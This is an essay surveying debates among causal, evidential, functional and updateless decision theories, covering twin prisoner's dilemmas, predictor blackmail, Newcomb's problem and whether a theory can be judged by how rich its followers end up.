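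These are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, with the twin in the predictor's place. CDT recommends defecting, because your act doesn't affect your twin's and defecting adds $1,000 whatever your twin does. Your twin reasons the same way, so you each leave with $1,000. EDT recommends cooperating, because your cooperation is evidence that your twin cooperates too.

FDT also recommends cooperating, but for a different reason. You and your twin are going through the same reasoning, and the question is how that reasoning should conclude. If it concludes in favour of cooperating, you get $1,000,000, and otherwise you get $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares say that both choices *subjunctively depend* on the function that both players compute. Levinstein and Soares (2020) use the same notion in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, their version of the theory for a philosophy journal. Subjunctive dependence is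 broader than causation but narrower than correlation. If calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, painting one green would not change the other.

In *Notes on Can You Control the Past*, comments sent to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, Nate Soares comes close to saying that you *are* your twin. He thinks that if two bodies have identical minds in identical surroundings, there is no further fact about which one is you: "You are the pattern, not the meat." But he distinguishes a whole mind from the much smaller part of it that settles a simple decision. Suppose two people play a game in which both do best by cooperating, then each draws a picture to make a child laugh, with a bonus if the pictures match. The same short calculation may settle the game for both, but their pictures will differ because drawing involves much more of each person's mind.

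Soares said that in the game, the calculation the two players share controls them both, and neither player controls the other. Carlsmith replied that it would still feel magical to him if his decision algorithm were also running in a "squid-person" ten light years away. Soares granted that this part of their disagreement might come down to how we define "you".

FDT therefore requires the claim that when you consider choosing differently, you should vary the calculation instead of the movements of one body. This is weaker than the claim that twins are one person, but it still requires some way of telling when two people are running the same calculation. That is easy for exact copies, but nobody has a general test for people who reach similar conclusions by slightly different reasoning. Critics suspect that FDT guarantees cooperation only between agents with exactly the same algorithm, which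 real people hardly ever have.

### Eight theories and two kinds of agent

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares wrote their paper, has suggested sorting decision theories by three questions. Does the agent suppose acts causally, or by conditioning on them? Does she take account of her observations before choosing, or follow the policy that looked best beforehand? And is she a physical object or an algorithm? With two answers to each question, there are eight theories:

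| What the agent is, and whether she updates | Causal | Evidential |
|---|---|---|
| Physical object, updates | CDT | EDT |
| Physical object, does not update | Updateless CDT | Updateless EDT |
| Algorithm, updates | Timeless decision theory (TDT) | An evidential version of TDT |
| Algorithm, does not update | FDT | UDT |

So unlike ordinary CDT, FDT is updateless and treats the agent as an algorithm. Only the second difference matters in the twin prisoner's dilemma, because neither player observes anything before choosing.

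A forum critic of the FDT papers uses the grid to argue that they compare theories in the wrong way:

1. Every decision problem includes an agent.
2. The physical and algorithmic views disagree about what that agent is. On the algorithmic view your twin is you, at least for the purposes of the decision, and on the physical view your twin is somebody else.
3. So theories that hold different views face different problems, even when the same words describe them.
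4. So if one theory's followers win more money, that does not show that it gives better advice.

The critic compares FDT and updateless CDT to two versions of utilitarianism that agree that only pleasure and suffering matter but disagree about which creatures are conscious. The two versions of utilitarianism often recommend different acts, but we would learn nothing about ethics by comparing their recommendations. The critic advises settling what an agent is first, then comparing theories that share that answer.

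Yudkowsky and Soares count the smoking case as one where FDT does better than EDT, but EDT also recommends smoking if the evidential decision theorist thinks of herself as an algorithm. If she smokes, it will be because her decision theory recommends it, which is not why most of the smokers in the statistics smoke. The correlation between smoking and cancer in that population is therefore not evidence about her. FDT's apparent advantage in this case comes from its view of the agent, not from its use of causal-style counterfactuals in place of conditional probabilities.

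### An agent made of genes

The critic also invented *genetic decision theory*, which defines an agent as a set of genes. Identical twins are therefore a single agent, so the theory recommends that they cooperate. They win $1,000,000 each, whereas two followers of CDT would win $1,000 each. It "outperforms" CDT here, but this is no reason to identify with your genes.

Some commenters replied that an ontology can be wrong in an ordinary way. If you grew up with an identical twin, you know that the two of you sometimes make different decisions. If you treat your twin as the same agent and cooperate, but your twin follows CDT and defects, you will get nothing. On this view, we can find out what to count as the same agent by observing how closely people's choices match.

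The critic agreed that the genetic ontology is a bad one and said that this was the point of the example. The ontology makes false predictions, and its winnings in one problem don't make up for them. If the algorithmic ontology is better than the physical one, its supporters should be able to show that by comparing their predictions, without appealing to winnings.

I don't think they can show it by observation alone. A causal decision theorist can be certain that her psychological twin will do whatever she does, and so predict both choices as accurately as a follower of FDT would. One commenter called CDT "delusional" for denying that the agent has copies. The critic answered that the agent may know about the copy and not care, since nothing she does will affect it. So we can use the behaviour of twins to refute the genetic ontology, but not to decide between the physical and algorithmic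 ones.

Step 3 of the critic's argument also seems too strong, because people can agree about which person in which room receives which sum, whatever they think an agent is. The argument does show that these sums can't establish an ontology. A causal decision theorist will say that followers of FDT get rich because they play against people who cooperate, and that each of them could have had another $1,000. Even people who agree about what an agent is dispute how to measure a theory's performance.

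### A threat that mostly reaches people who pay

Beliefs about other possible worlds become important when you already know something that your choice was supposed to influence. Elias Schmied gives such a case in *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*. A predictor knows an embarrassing secret about you and threatens to publish it unless you pay him $100. Threats cost him a little, so he makes them only to people he expects to pay. Suppose, for illustration, that his forecasts are right 99 per cent of the time and that exposure would cost you $1,000.

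If your policy is to pay, you will receive a threat 99 per cent of the time, at an average cost of 0.99 × $100 = $99. If your policy is to refuse, he will threaten you by mistake 1 per cent of the time, at an average cost of 0.01 × $1,000 = $10. But once the threat has arrived, the comparison is different:

| | Average cost before any threat | Cost once the threat has arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | $99 | $100 |
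| Refuse | $10 | $1,000 |

CDT and EDT recommend paying at that point, which saves $900, while FDT and UDT recommend refusing. A follower of FDT still uses the left-hand column, because when she imagines refusing, she imagines a predictor who foresaw it and very probably never threatened her. With these amounts, refusing is the better policy if the predictor is right more than about 91 per cent of the time. That threshold is lower if exposure costs less. At 60 per cent accuracy, refusing is better as long as exposure costs less than $150.

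Nobody disputes that you should turn yourself into a person who refuses if you get the chance beforehand. Schmied is asking about someone who had no such chance, perhaps because she had never thought about the question, or because she is an AI that somebody blackmails the moment it is created. It is true that people who refuse rarely receive threats, but she has received one. Schmied argues that only a metaphysical claim could make it sensible for her to refuse now, and he sees three candidates:

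- **Other branches of reality exist.** She is in a branch with a threat, but there are other branches, and her refusal makes a difference to what happens there. Among 100 branches containing people like her, refusers lose $1,000 in total and payers lose $9,900.
- **Her choice affects whether this reality happened.** If she refuses, then the threat was never made, and something else happened instead.
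- **She may be an abstract computation.** She is then the decision process itself, not the body that follows it, and the result of that process determines whether the predictor threatens anyone.

Schmied sets aside predictors who simulate you in detail. With such a predictor, you could wonder whether you were the simulation and refuse for the sake of the person outside it. FDT is supposed to apply to cruder predictors too.

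He thinks something close to these claims is true, but complains that supporters of FDT don't state them, so opponents sense something odd about the theory but can't say what it is. The debate then gets stuck on what "rational" means.

But the first claim isn't enough to justify refusing. David Lewis believed that other possible worlds are as real as ours, and he was also one of the main defenders of CDT. He thought that nothing we do can cause anything in another world, so their existence would give him no reason to lose $900 in this one. To get from other branches to refusing, you must also accept a supposition rule on which your choice here counts as making a difference there, and you must care about the people in those branches. (Schmied mentions that someone might care about them without believing in them, but doubts that anybody really would.)

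One commenter also questioned what the difference would be. You cannot prevent blackmail in a branch that has none, so your choice can only increase the weight of such branches relative to your own. Schmied conceded that he had put it too briefly.

### What the FDT paper assumes

Yudkowsky and Soares don't endorse any of the three claims. They treat imagined scenarios as scratch paper. They also say that a follower of FDT need not believe in backwards causation, and that one who understands modern physics will know that no signal travels from her choice to the earlier prediction. They write as if there were mathematical objects that agents implement, but say in a footnote that this is only to simplify the exposition. Schmied claims that the paper doesn't mention metaphysical commitments at all, which is not quite right, since Yudkowsky and Soares mention several that they decline to make.

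It is harder to say whether their reasoning works without such commitments. They discuss a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box if and only if she expects the agent to take that box alone on seeing it full. The agent can see that it *is* full. CDT and EDT both recommend taking the other $1,000 as well, but FDT recommends leaving it. If we assume that she would take both boxes on finding the second one empty, her expected winnings on FDT are

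0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

if her procedure's output on seeing a full box is to take one box, and

0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

if its output is to take both.

In Yudkowsky and Soares's account, she reasons that if the procedure she is now running had the other output, the box would probably be empty, and her brain would not be running this procedure, because she would be looking at an empty box. Schmied takes this as a sign of Platonism, the view that abstract objects exist, because the thinker seems to be the procedure rather than the brain. Her reasoning can also be read less exotically, as a calculation using a diagram of what depends on what. She can do that calculation without doubting that the box in front of her is full.

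The calculation does not give her a reason to act on its result, though. Yudkowsky and Soares offer three reasons, and say that the first two depend on the third. She would have committed herself to taking one box if somebody had warned her about the problem, her theory never leads her to pay to avoid information, and people who follow it end up richer. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed their paper, likewise takes its main idea to be that a pattern of behaviour should be judged by how good it is for the agent. But Schmied thinks this kind of reason has no force for someone who has already received the threat. The paper's formula may be metaphysically neutral even if no neutral argument would persuade her to use it.

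Some people close to the project think the ontology was its main point. Schmied quotes Garrabrant, who sees the paper mostly as an argument that you should identify with your algorithm, and Rob Bensinger, who agreed.

Soares is more open about metaphysics in his notes to Carlsmith. He says that someone in such a case who imagines breaking the pattern the predictor foresaw is imagining a contradiction, at least if the predictor was accurate. He compares it to being offered either a cookie or a bonk on the head and told that you will choose the bonk. If you take the cookie, you make the description of the offer false, and nobody has told you what you get in that case. In the blackmail case we do know what happens, because someone the predictor correctly expects to refuse never receives a threat. Carlsmith thought an objector might call this way of imagining the options "flat out metaphysically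 wrong". Soares replied that this would be a valid objection to his position, but that accusing him of passing up guaranteed money is not.

Soares also argues that his reasoning works even if predictors are imperfect. We can divide any such problem into a case where the predictor is right and a case where the predictor is wrong. Everybody agrees about what to do in the second case, and Soares says the leading theories also agree about how to combine the two, so they can only disagree about the case where the predictor is right.

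This overlooks a disagreement about the weights. Before any threat, the predictor has a 99 per cent chance of being right about you. If you have received a threat and you take that into account when you consider refusing, you must conclude that he was wrong, so the case where he is right gets no weight and refusing costs $1,000. A follower of FDT keeps the weight at 99 per cent even after a threat. Updateless theories and the others disagree about whether she should.

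### Refusing without the metaphysics

Schmied anticipates the reply that every decision theory requires agents to imagine things that never happen, since a person who is going to pay must still consider refusing. He answers that under other theories she imagines options she could make actual by choosing them, whereas under FDT she imagines making her current situation impossible. A defender may add that these impossible situations occur only in calculations. But Schmied thinks that if the agent has to decide *as if* her refusal would very probably mean that the threat never happened, she has adopted a metaphysical stance in practice, and that this stance should be stated even though it makes decisions easier.

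Another reply relies only on the predictor's model of you. The model may not contain your whole mind, but it contains your way of deciding, so perhaps the thing that is deciding is in the predictor's head and nobody has really received a threat. Schmied objects that you are having a rich experience of being blackmailed, which a simple model would not have. To get FDT's figures, you would have to give this experience no weight at all. You would have to doubt that you are having it, not just that it is accurate, and Descartes thought nobody could doubt that they were having an experience.

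He also rejects the reply that followers of FDT almost never end up in this situation, which is little help to a follower who is already in it. He prefers to question whether existing and not existing are deeply different, but he counts that as metaphysics too.

Some of his readers thought no metaphysics was necessary. One argued that an agent can be certain she is experiencing the threat and still follow a rule that ignores this fact when she chooses. Another said that someone with entirely normal beliefs about the world could hold that an act is good if it belongs to the most successful strategy. Schmied asked in what sense refusing is the most successful strategy for a newly created AI when it makes things worse for that AI. The commenter answered that the AI would compare strategies using its model of the predictor's reasoning, and needn't regard the imagined alternatives as real, since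 they don't affect what it expects to see.

Both readers are proposing a norm rather than making a claim about what exists. The norm is that an agent should judge her acts as parts of a policy, which she evaluates without using what she has since observed. Schmied is right that someone who has already received the threat and wants only what is best for herself from now on has no reason to accept this norm. But what she lacks may be the norm itself rather than a metaphysical belief.

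A different commenter gave poker as an example of such a norm. He said that game theorists may advise you to roll a die and fold on certain results, even when raising has the higher expected value, and that nobody accuses them of believing in other worlds. The comparison fails because a player in an equilibrium randomises only between moves that have the same expected value against the other side's strategy. Folding because of the die roll therefore loses no expected value, whereas refusing the blackmailer costs $900.

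### Wei Dai's assumptions and the digits of pi

Wei Dai replied to Schmied that UDT's assumptions had been explicit from the start. His first post on the theory described the decision maker as a program that cares about what happens in other programs or mathematical structures. Dai recommended, as a default, the multiverse of mathematical structures that the physicist Max Tegmark had proposed in *Is “the theory of everything” merely the ultimate ensemble theory?* (1997).

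Dai gave two alternative reasons for adopting this default. We can't rule out that Tegmark's proposal is true, or we might care about mathematical structures directly, in which case they would not have to exist physically. So even the most openly metaphysical of these theories could rest on a preference instead of a metaphysical claim. Dai thinks FDT has become better known than UDT mainly because it appeared in an academic paper. Dai also thinks philosophers might have taken more interest if MIRI had presented this work as showing that decision theory is more puzzling than anyone had realised.

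If all possible worlds exist, the worlds an agent doesn't observe are still there, so she has no reason to drop them from her calculations. This naturally explains why she should not update. Dai pointed out that the explanation doesn't extend to mathematics, because it seems to make no sense to say that *impossible* worlds exist too.

Counterfactual mugging shows the problem. Suppose the predictor uses the twentieth decimal digit of pi instead of a coin, and neither of you has worked it out. If the digit is even, he asks you for $10. If it is odd, he pays you $100, provided you would have paid if it were even. While you think odd and even are equally likely, a policy of paying is worth $45 more than refusing, just as with the coin. Then you calculate the digit and find that it is 6. With a coin, you could say you were paying for the sake of a branch where it landed heads, but there is no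 branch where this digit is odd.

Schmied suggested that you could still doubt your own calculation. You can't hold all of it in your mind at once, so the digit might be odd, and you might be a deluded version of yourself whose willingness to pay earns $100. But this justifies paying only if you think the chance of a mistake exceeds 1 in 11, and anyone who has looked the digit up will be far more confident than that. Another commenter objected that the proposal requires an agent who reasons incorrectly. Schmied later withdrew some of his wording.

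FDT has a similar difficulty. Yudkowsky and Soares are encouraged that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture (that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two) were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. But nobody knows whether the conjecture is true, while the person who has worked out the digit of pi knows the answer and still has to reason about what would follow if the answer were different. According to Dai, the early versions of UDT do update on mathematical discoveries, and his later attempt to change this was not very satisfying.

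### Commitment theory

In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, Schmied proposes an alternative for people who want most of FDT's advice without its metaphysics. Everyone agrees that you should commit in advance to refusing blackmail of this kind. But you can't foresee every situation in which a commitment would have been useful, so he suggests making one general commitment now, which he calls the *great commitment*, to always do whatever it would have been good to have committed to.

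If you made the commitment last year and the blackmailer studies you today, he will probably see that you would refuse, and leave you alone. If he makes a mistake and threatens you anyway, you refuse out of loyalty to your past self. This requires that people can change how they will behave later, as they do when they tell themselves in the evening to get up early, but it doesn't require you to believe in other branches or abstract selves. Schmied says the practical recommendations are the same as FDT's, even in a harsher case, adapted from Will MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, where keeping the commitment means burning to death.

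The recommendations are the same only for people who have already made the commitment. Commitment theory can't recommend refusal to the newly created AI, because the AI has no past commitment to keep. It also can't justify calling refusal *rational* once the threat has arrived. For Schmied, decision theory determines which choices are rational, while commitment theory covers how we should force our future selves to be irrational.

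He calls the great commitment "tautologically" good, but this is doubtful when the forecast has already been made. Suppose the blackmailer made his forecast yesterday and will act on it tomorrow. If you commit today to refusing, you can't change the forecast, and if he does threaten you, the commitment will cost you $900. A causal decision theorist would therefore leave this threat out of her commitment. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise observe that, by CDT's own standards, its followers should adopt a different theory for future problems but keep using CDT in problems of this kind that are already under way. Schmied thinks this makes almost no difference to human beings, because nobody has been studying them closely enough to make such a forecast.

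The commitment is also vague. One reader wondered whether he had just committed himself to demanding $9 out of every $10 in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to divide some money and neither gets anything if the other rejects the offer. That commitment would benefit him if the other player gave in, but not if the other player had made the same one. Schmied leaves such details to future research.

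Dai objected that the proposal gives up too much. He would rather look for an account of rationality on which we should always do what is rational, and he saw no reason to abandon that search to make the advice easier to accept. Schmied replied that commitment theory was meant to start conversations. He thinks it fails in the end because nobody can avoid the metaphysical questions.

### The argument that the other worlds are real

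Schmied's summary of his series, *Decision theory and metaphysics*, describes a final step in which he argues that the metaphysics FDT needs is true. The argument starts from *freak observers*, which are momentary accidents that happen to have the same experience as an ordinary person and then fall apart. An example is a Boltzmann brain, a brain that forms by chance out of random particles. In outline, it goes like this:

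1. You can't be certain that your present experience is not that of a freak observer.
2. Freak observers could occur in almost any universe with enough complicated matter in it.
3. So for each of these universes, there is some chance that it is the real one and that you are an accident inside it.
4. If your choices can make a difference to such a universe, you should give it some weight when you decide.
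5. So in practice you will always treat all these universes as at least slightly real, which is as much as anyone can mean by saying that they exist.

Now suppose you have received the blackmailer's threat. Your experience may be an accident, with the blackmailer in the real world still deciding whether to threaten the ordinary version of you. If you are disposed to refuse, he will probably foresee that she would refuse too, and leave her alone. Your refusal then benefits her, though you are about to disintegrate.

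Critics objected to step 5 because treating a universe as if it might be real does not make it real. Step 4 is a bigger problem for anyone who hopes the argument will persuade a causal decision theorist, because a freak observer who vanishes in a moment has no effect on a predictor elsewhere in the universe. Schmied acknowledges that he is assuming evidential or logical ways of supposing an act. Without them, your choice makes no difference to the ordinary version of you, even if she is real.

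Even with that assumption, a slight chance that your experience is an accident is not enough to justify refusing. If it is an accident, refusing saves the ordinary version of you an average of $89, the difference between the two policies. If it isn't, refusing costs you $900. If you care about her as much as yourself and assign fixed probabilities to the two possibilities, you should refuse only if you are more than 91 per cent confident that your experience is an accident, and hardly anyone is that confident.

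Schmied gets the result he wants by weighting the universes differently. He assumes that, before you consider any observations, the universes without a threat don't have much less weight than those with one. He then lets your choice affect the weights, so that deciding to refuse greatly reduces the weight of the universes with a threat. This is close to the updateless reasoning that the metaphysics was supposed to justify. He doesn't claim to have established the weights, and he accepts that anyone who gives the universes without a threat very little weight should pay.

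## Can we pick the right theory by seeing which one does better?

Supporters of one-boxing often leave the metaphysics alone and point to the money. In Yudkowsky's *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, a two-boxer explains that taking both boxes is better whatever the opaque one contains, and a one-boxer replies, "If you're so rational, why ain'cha rich?" Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, set the argument out in steps:

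1. In Newcomb problems, one-boxers get more on average than two-boxers.
2. Everyone can see this.
3. So one-boxing foreseeably does better than two-boxing.
4. So CDT recommends the option that everyone can foresee will do worse.

They conclude that it is rational to take one box. Nobody disputes the averages of $990,000 and $11,000.

### Lewis's reply

In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis answered that two-boxers never had a choice about the million. By the time they chose, the opaque box was empty for nearly all of them, and they could decide only whether to take the $1,000. The riches, he wrote, were "reserved for the irrational". Anyone who is good at predicting behaviour can make irrational people rich by rewarding them in advance.

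Suppose 5,000 people take one box, 5,000 take both, and the predictor is right about 99 per cent of each group:

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | 4,950 people get $1,000,000 | 50 people get $0 | $990,000 |
| Two-boxers | 50 people get $1,001,000 | 4,950 people get $1,000 | $11,000 |

One-boxers as a group are far ahead of two-boxers, but among people who faced the same contents, two-boxers are ahead by $1,000 in both columns.

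Lewis concluded, with regret, that one-boxers don't have to accept his moral that a predictor can reward irrationality. To reward what EDT counts as irrational, the predictor would have to leave the million only for people he expects to make whichever choice EDT counts as *irrational*. With the usual prizes, EDT counts one-boxing as irrational if it raises the probability of a full box by less than 0.001. But then the predictor would leave the million for people he expects to one-box, so one-boxing would be strong evidence that the box is full, and EDT would recommend it. Supposing that EDT counts two-boxing as irrational leads to the same contradiction in reverse. And if EDT ranked the choices equally, the predictor would never leave the million, so the extra $1,000 would make two-boxing better. Such a predictor is therefore impossible.

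An evidential decision theorist therefore never expects, at the time of choosing, that the irrational choice will make her rich, because expecting this would make the choice rational by her standard. If she loses, the loss must surprise her. Skalse's recipe for beating any theory works against EDT in this way, because a follower who knew what EDT recommended would know what the opaque box contained, and EDT would then recommend the other box. Two-boxers can't say that their loss surprised them, because they expected it. Lewis, a two-boxer, called the result a standoff. His side can go on thinking that the one-boxers' millions prove nothing, and one-boxers can consistently go on thinking that they do.

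His excuse isn't available in every case. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) describe situations in which CDT leads people to lose money voluntarily. In one, a seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and you may buy one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 in each box that she predicted you wouldn't buy, and her predictions are right 75 per cent of the time. Whichever box you buy has only a 25 per cent chance of containing $3, so buyers lose 25 cents on average. But she can't have predicted that you would buy both, so at least one box contains $3. If you follow CDT, you must therefore think that at least one of the boxes has a 50 per cent or higher chance of containing the money. You value that box at $1.50 or more, so you buy it. You could have kept your dollar, so you can't say that you never had the chance to do better.

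### When evidentialists end up poorer

Evidential decision theorists also sometimes end up with less money and have to explain why. Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* presents the dispute as a conversation between Erica, who takes one box, and Chloe, who takes both. Chloe protests that Erica had more money in front of her, then reminds her of an earlier game in which both boxes were transparent. In that game EDT, like CDT, recommends taking both. The predictor foresees this, so followers of EDT usually find the larger prize missing, while people who would leave the $1,000 behind usually find the larger prize in its box. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, concludes that evidential decision theorists' riches do not vindicate their theory, because their success doesn't generalise.

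Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, has a case where EDT does worse than a version of CDT. Somebody tosses a fair coin and shows it to you but not to a demon. You say "Up" or "Down", and the demon then guesses how the coin landed. He wants to guess correctly, and he predicted beforehand, almost infallibly, what you would say on heads and what you would say on tails. If your word gives him no information, or surprises him, he guesses at random. Your payoffs, in units of utility, are:

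| Coin | You say | He guesses heads | He guesses tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads | Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails | Down | 0 | 44 |

On heads, everyone says "Up". On tails, what you can expect depends on what he predicted you would say:

| On tails | He predicted "Up" | He predicted "Down" |
|---|---|---|
| Say "Up" | 34 | 40 |
| Say "Down" | 22 | 44 |

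EDT compares 34 with 44, on the assumption that the demon has foreseen the agent's choice, and so recommends "Down". An agent who follows EDT therefore always reveals to the demon how the coin landed. She gets 40 on heads and 44 on tails, an average of 42.

Causal decision theorists disagree about cases like this one, where neither act is better under every prediction the demon could have made. In Gallow's version of CDT, you add up each row. "Up" scores 74 and "Down" 66, so you say "Up" on tails as well. The demon then learns nothing and has to guess, and you average 127 over the four equally likely results.

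If average riches showed which theory was right, evidential decision theorists should switch to Gallow's theory here, and Gallow should switch to theirs in Newcomb's problem. Weatherson thinks the argument from riches proves too much, and he isn't arguing for either theory. He also shows that the argument's results can be arbitrary. If we reduce the prize of 400 to 50, the average for Gallow's theory falls to 39.5 and EDT is ahead. But you can win that prize only on heads, when both theories recommend "Up", so changing it reverses the ranking without affecting the one choice they disagree about.

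### Eight meanings of "better"

*Decision Theory Anti-realism* lists eight things that someone could mean by calling one theory, XDT, better than another:

- If a miracle overrode the agent's make-up at the moment of choice, choosing as XDT recommends would have the better result.
- Actual agents whose choices agree with XDT do better.
- Actual agents who adopt or apply XDT do better.
- If a miracle fixed the agent's make-up at the outset, a make-up that led to XDT's choices would have the better result.
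- If a miracle fixed her make-up at the outset, a make-up that led her to apply XDT would have the better result.
- Agents whose make-up inclines them to adopt XDT when they think about it do better.
- Programmers who build agents to prefer XDT's choices produce agents that do better.
- Programmers who themselves accept XDT produce agents that do better.

These readings give different answers in Newcomb's problem. On one reading, a miracle the predictor didn't foresee changes someone's choice at the moment she makes it. If her make-up would have led her to take one box, the predictor has probably filled the opaque box, so she averages $990,000 when she takes one box and $991,000 when a miracle makes her take both. If her make-up would have led her to take both, she averages $11,000 when she does so and $10,000 when a miracle makes her take only one. Two-boxing is $1,000 better in either case.

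The post's author doubts that this is a sensible test. He imagines a "Floating Decision Theory" that agrees with CDT except that it tells people who have fallen off the Empire State Building to float gently to the ground. Floating would be better than falling, but this doesn't count in the theory's favour because nobody can float. If the predictor succeeds because an agent's make-up fixes her choice, then the choice the miracle gives her may be no more available than floating. A commenter replied that a decision theory should handle the options you have, and that if floating were one of them, you should take it. That seems right, but it leaves open which options a predictable person has.

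Comparing actual choosers involves no miracles, and one-boxers average $979,000 more than two-boxers. They are ahead by the same amount if a miracle fixes the agent's make-up before the prediction, because the predictor then examines the make-up that the miracle produced. But if the miracle came an hour after the prediction, the contents of the opaque box would depend on her old make-up, and two-boxing would be better by $1,000.

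We can compare how people who actually choose differently fare, or how someone would fare if she were given one way of deciding or another in advance. The two comparisons have the same result in Newcomb's problem but not in the smoking case. In the version where smoking is worth 10 and cancer is worth −100, actual abstainers do better than actual smokers by 8 on average. But if a miracle gave someone a way of deciding that led her to smoke, without changing her genes, she would enjoy smoking and be no more likely to get cancer.

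| What we compare | Newcomb's problem | Smoking gene | Theory with the same verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same agent, with her act overridden | Two boxes, by $1,000 | Smoke, by 10 | CDT |
| Actual agents who chose differently | One box, by $979,000 | Abstain, by 8 | EDT |
| The same agent, with her way of deciding fixed in advance | One box, by $979,000 | Smoke, by 10 | FDT |

CDT and EDT can tie if we compare the programs written by people who accept them. Suppose a programmer who accepts CDT is writing an agent that will face Newcomb's problem next year, and the predictor will study the program before filling the box. Her choice of program will affect the prediction, so she should write a one-boxer according to CDT. A programmer who accepts EDT will also write a one-boxer, and both programs will average $990,000. So whether CDT does better than EDT, worse or equally well in the same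 problem depends on what "better" means.

### Scoring a theory by its own standard

The last column of the table illustrates a general difficulty, which Caspar Oesterheld raised in a post called *The lack of performance metrics for CDT versus EDT, etc.* A decision theory is already a way of measuring how good an act is. In every problem, CDT's recommendations are best by definition if we score acts by their causal expected utility, and EDT's are best by definition if we use probabilities conditional on the act. To test the theories against each other, we would need a measure that doesn't presuppose either of them, and Oesterheld argues that no such measure exists.

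Everyone can agree about how much money each player has at the end, but we still have to decide which players to compare. If we average the winnings of everyone who took one box, we weight each outcome by how often it occurs among those players, which in the long run is EDT's formula. A causal decision theorist instead compares what a player got with what the same player would have got by choosing differently.

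We run into the same problem if we let an agent learn from experience. In *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory*, Oesterheld (2018) shows that agents who repeat whatever has worked best so far end up following EDT, which he calls trivial to prove. The result means that anyone who judges acts by their track record has already adopted the evidential standard, perhaps without realising it.

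The charge of circularity is a little hasty, though, because a standard can favour one theory and still have independent appeal. Many people who have never heard of EDT would be suspicious of a rule that predictably leaves its followers poorer. They could also argue that the best explanation of the one-boxers' wealth is that one-boxers choose more rationally.

Two-boxers say the one-boxers are richer because they had more money in front of them. Wolfgang Schwarz's post *Poor one-boxers* adds that they would be even richer if they had taken both boxes. Gallow's Chloe concludes that the sign of rationality is how much wealth people create in the long run, not how much they have. She too connects rationality with success, but by her measure two-boxing adds $1,000 that one-boxing forgoes. Both measures have some intuitive appeal, so we can't choose between them by appealing to success.

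### A tournament of agents

One forum commenter suggested avoiding these arguments with an experiment. We could program agents with different theories, release them into a simulated world full of predictors and prisoner's dilemmas, and see which theory wins. The political scientist Robert Axelrod did something similar with strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Another commenter pointed out that the winner will depend on how often each problem occurs, unless one theory does at least as well as the rest in every problem.

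A case from Schwarz, which he calls Newcomb's Revenge, shows how much this can matter. A demon has tried to work out what you would do in Newcomb's problem. She has put a million in the opaque box if she thinks you would take both boxes *there*, and has left it empty if she thinks you would take one. Suppose she is right 99 per cent of the time and everyone takes both boxes in front of her, since she doesn't care what they do now. The average winnings are then:

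| Disposition in Newcomb's problem | Newcomb's problem | Newcomb's Revenge |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Take both boxes | $11,000 | $991,000 |

One-boxers win the tournament if Newcomb's problem makes up more than about 50.03 per cent of the rounds, and two-boxers win if it makes up less. Yudkowsky and Soares would exclude Newcomb's Revenge as unfair, because it pays people for what they would do in a different problem. Schwarz doesn't see why that should exclude it. He thinks the two cases are about equally far-fetched, and that without more information about the world we can't say which disposition is more profitable.

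The mixture of players also affects the result. *99LDT x 1CDT oneshot PD tournament as arguable counterexample to LDT doing better than CDT* describes a one-shot prisoner's dilemma (PD) tournament with 99 LDT agents and one CDT agent. LDT stands for logical decision theory, the family that includes FDT and UDT. Suppose the payoffs are those of the twin case and players can't tell whom they are facing. An LDT agent knows that 98 of her 99 possible opponents reason as she does, so she cooperates and averages about $990,000. The CDT agent defects against people who cooperate and gets $1,001,000. But if everyone were a CDT agent, each would get $1,000, while in a field of only LDT agents each would get $1,000,000. So CDT does better if we compare agents within the mixed tournament, but LDT does better if we compare whole populations.

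We would also have to choose how to add up the winnings. Suppose each round offers an even-money bet that you win 60 per cent of the time. Agents who stake everything in all ten rounds multiply their money by 6.2 on average, but more than 99 per cent of them finish with nothing. Agents who stake a fifth of their money each time multiply it by only 1.5 on average, but those who win six rounds, the most likely result, finish about 22 per cent ahead. The first group does better on average wealth, but the second does better if we count how many agents end up richer than they started. In a similar forum discussion about which AI agents would come to control the most resources in a free market, one participant observed that however you formalise "control of resources", the agents who make decisions according to that definition will do well.

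If you know which problems your agents will face and what you want from them, you can still use a simulated tournament to choose a program. But the designer has to settle both questions before the first round.

### Four kinds of winning

Perhaps we could find a more modest standard that every sensible person accepts and that still excludes some theories. Clifton and DiGiovanni, who work on AI safety, examine four candidates in *Winning isn't enough*. They are mainly interested in how to form beliefs and make decisions about the distant future, but they intend their argument to cover the choice between CDT, EDT and their rivals.

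One candidate is to avoid *dominated strategies*, plans that are certain to leave you worse off than some alternative. Many arguments for the standard theory of rational belief and choice rely on this test, typically by showing that if you violate certain axioms, somebody could sell you a series of bets that is sure to lose you money overall. Clifton and DiGiovanni reply that these arguments show only that your behaviour must look *as if* it came from some set of probabilities and utilities. They don't establish which probabilities you should have, or that you must calculate with any. Someone who uses ranges of probability instead of exact figures can also avoid sure losses by following a suitable rule for choosing among plans.

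It also isn't always obvious what counts as a loss. A commenter on *Decision Theory Anti-realism* describes buying a luxury sedan for $10,000 on Monday and trading it plus $5 for a motorcycle on Tuesday. On Wednesday he trades the motorcycle plus $5 for a sports car, and on Thursday he sells the sports car for $9,995, which leaves him $15 poorer, but he got to drive all three vehicles.

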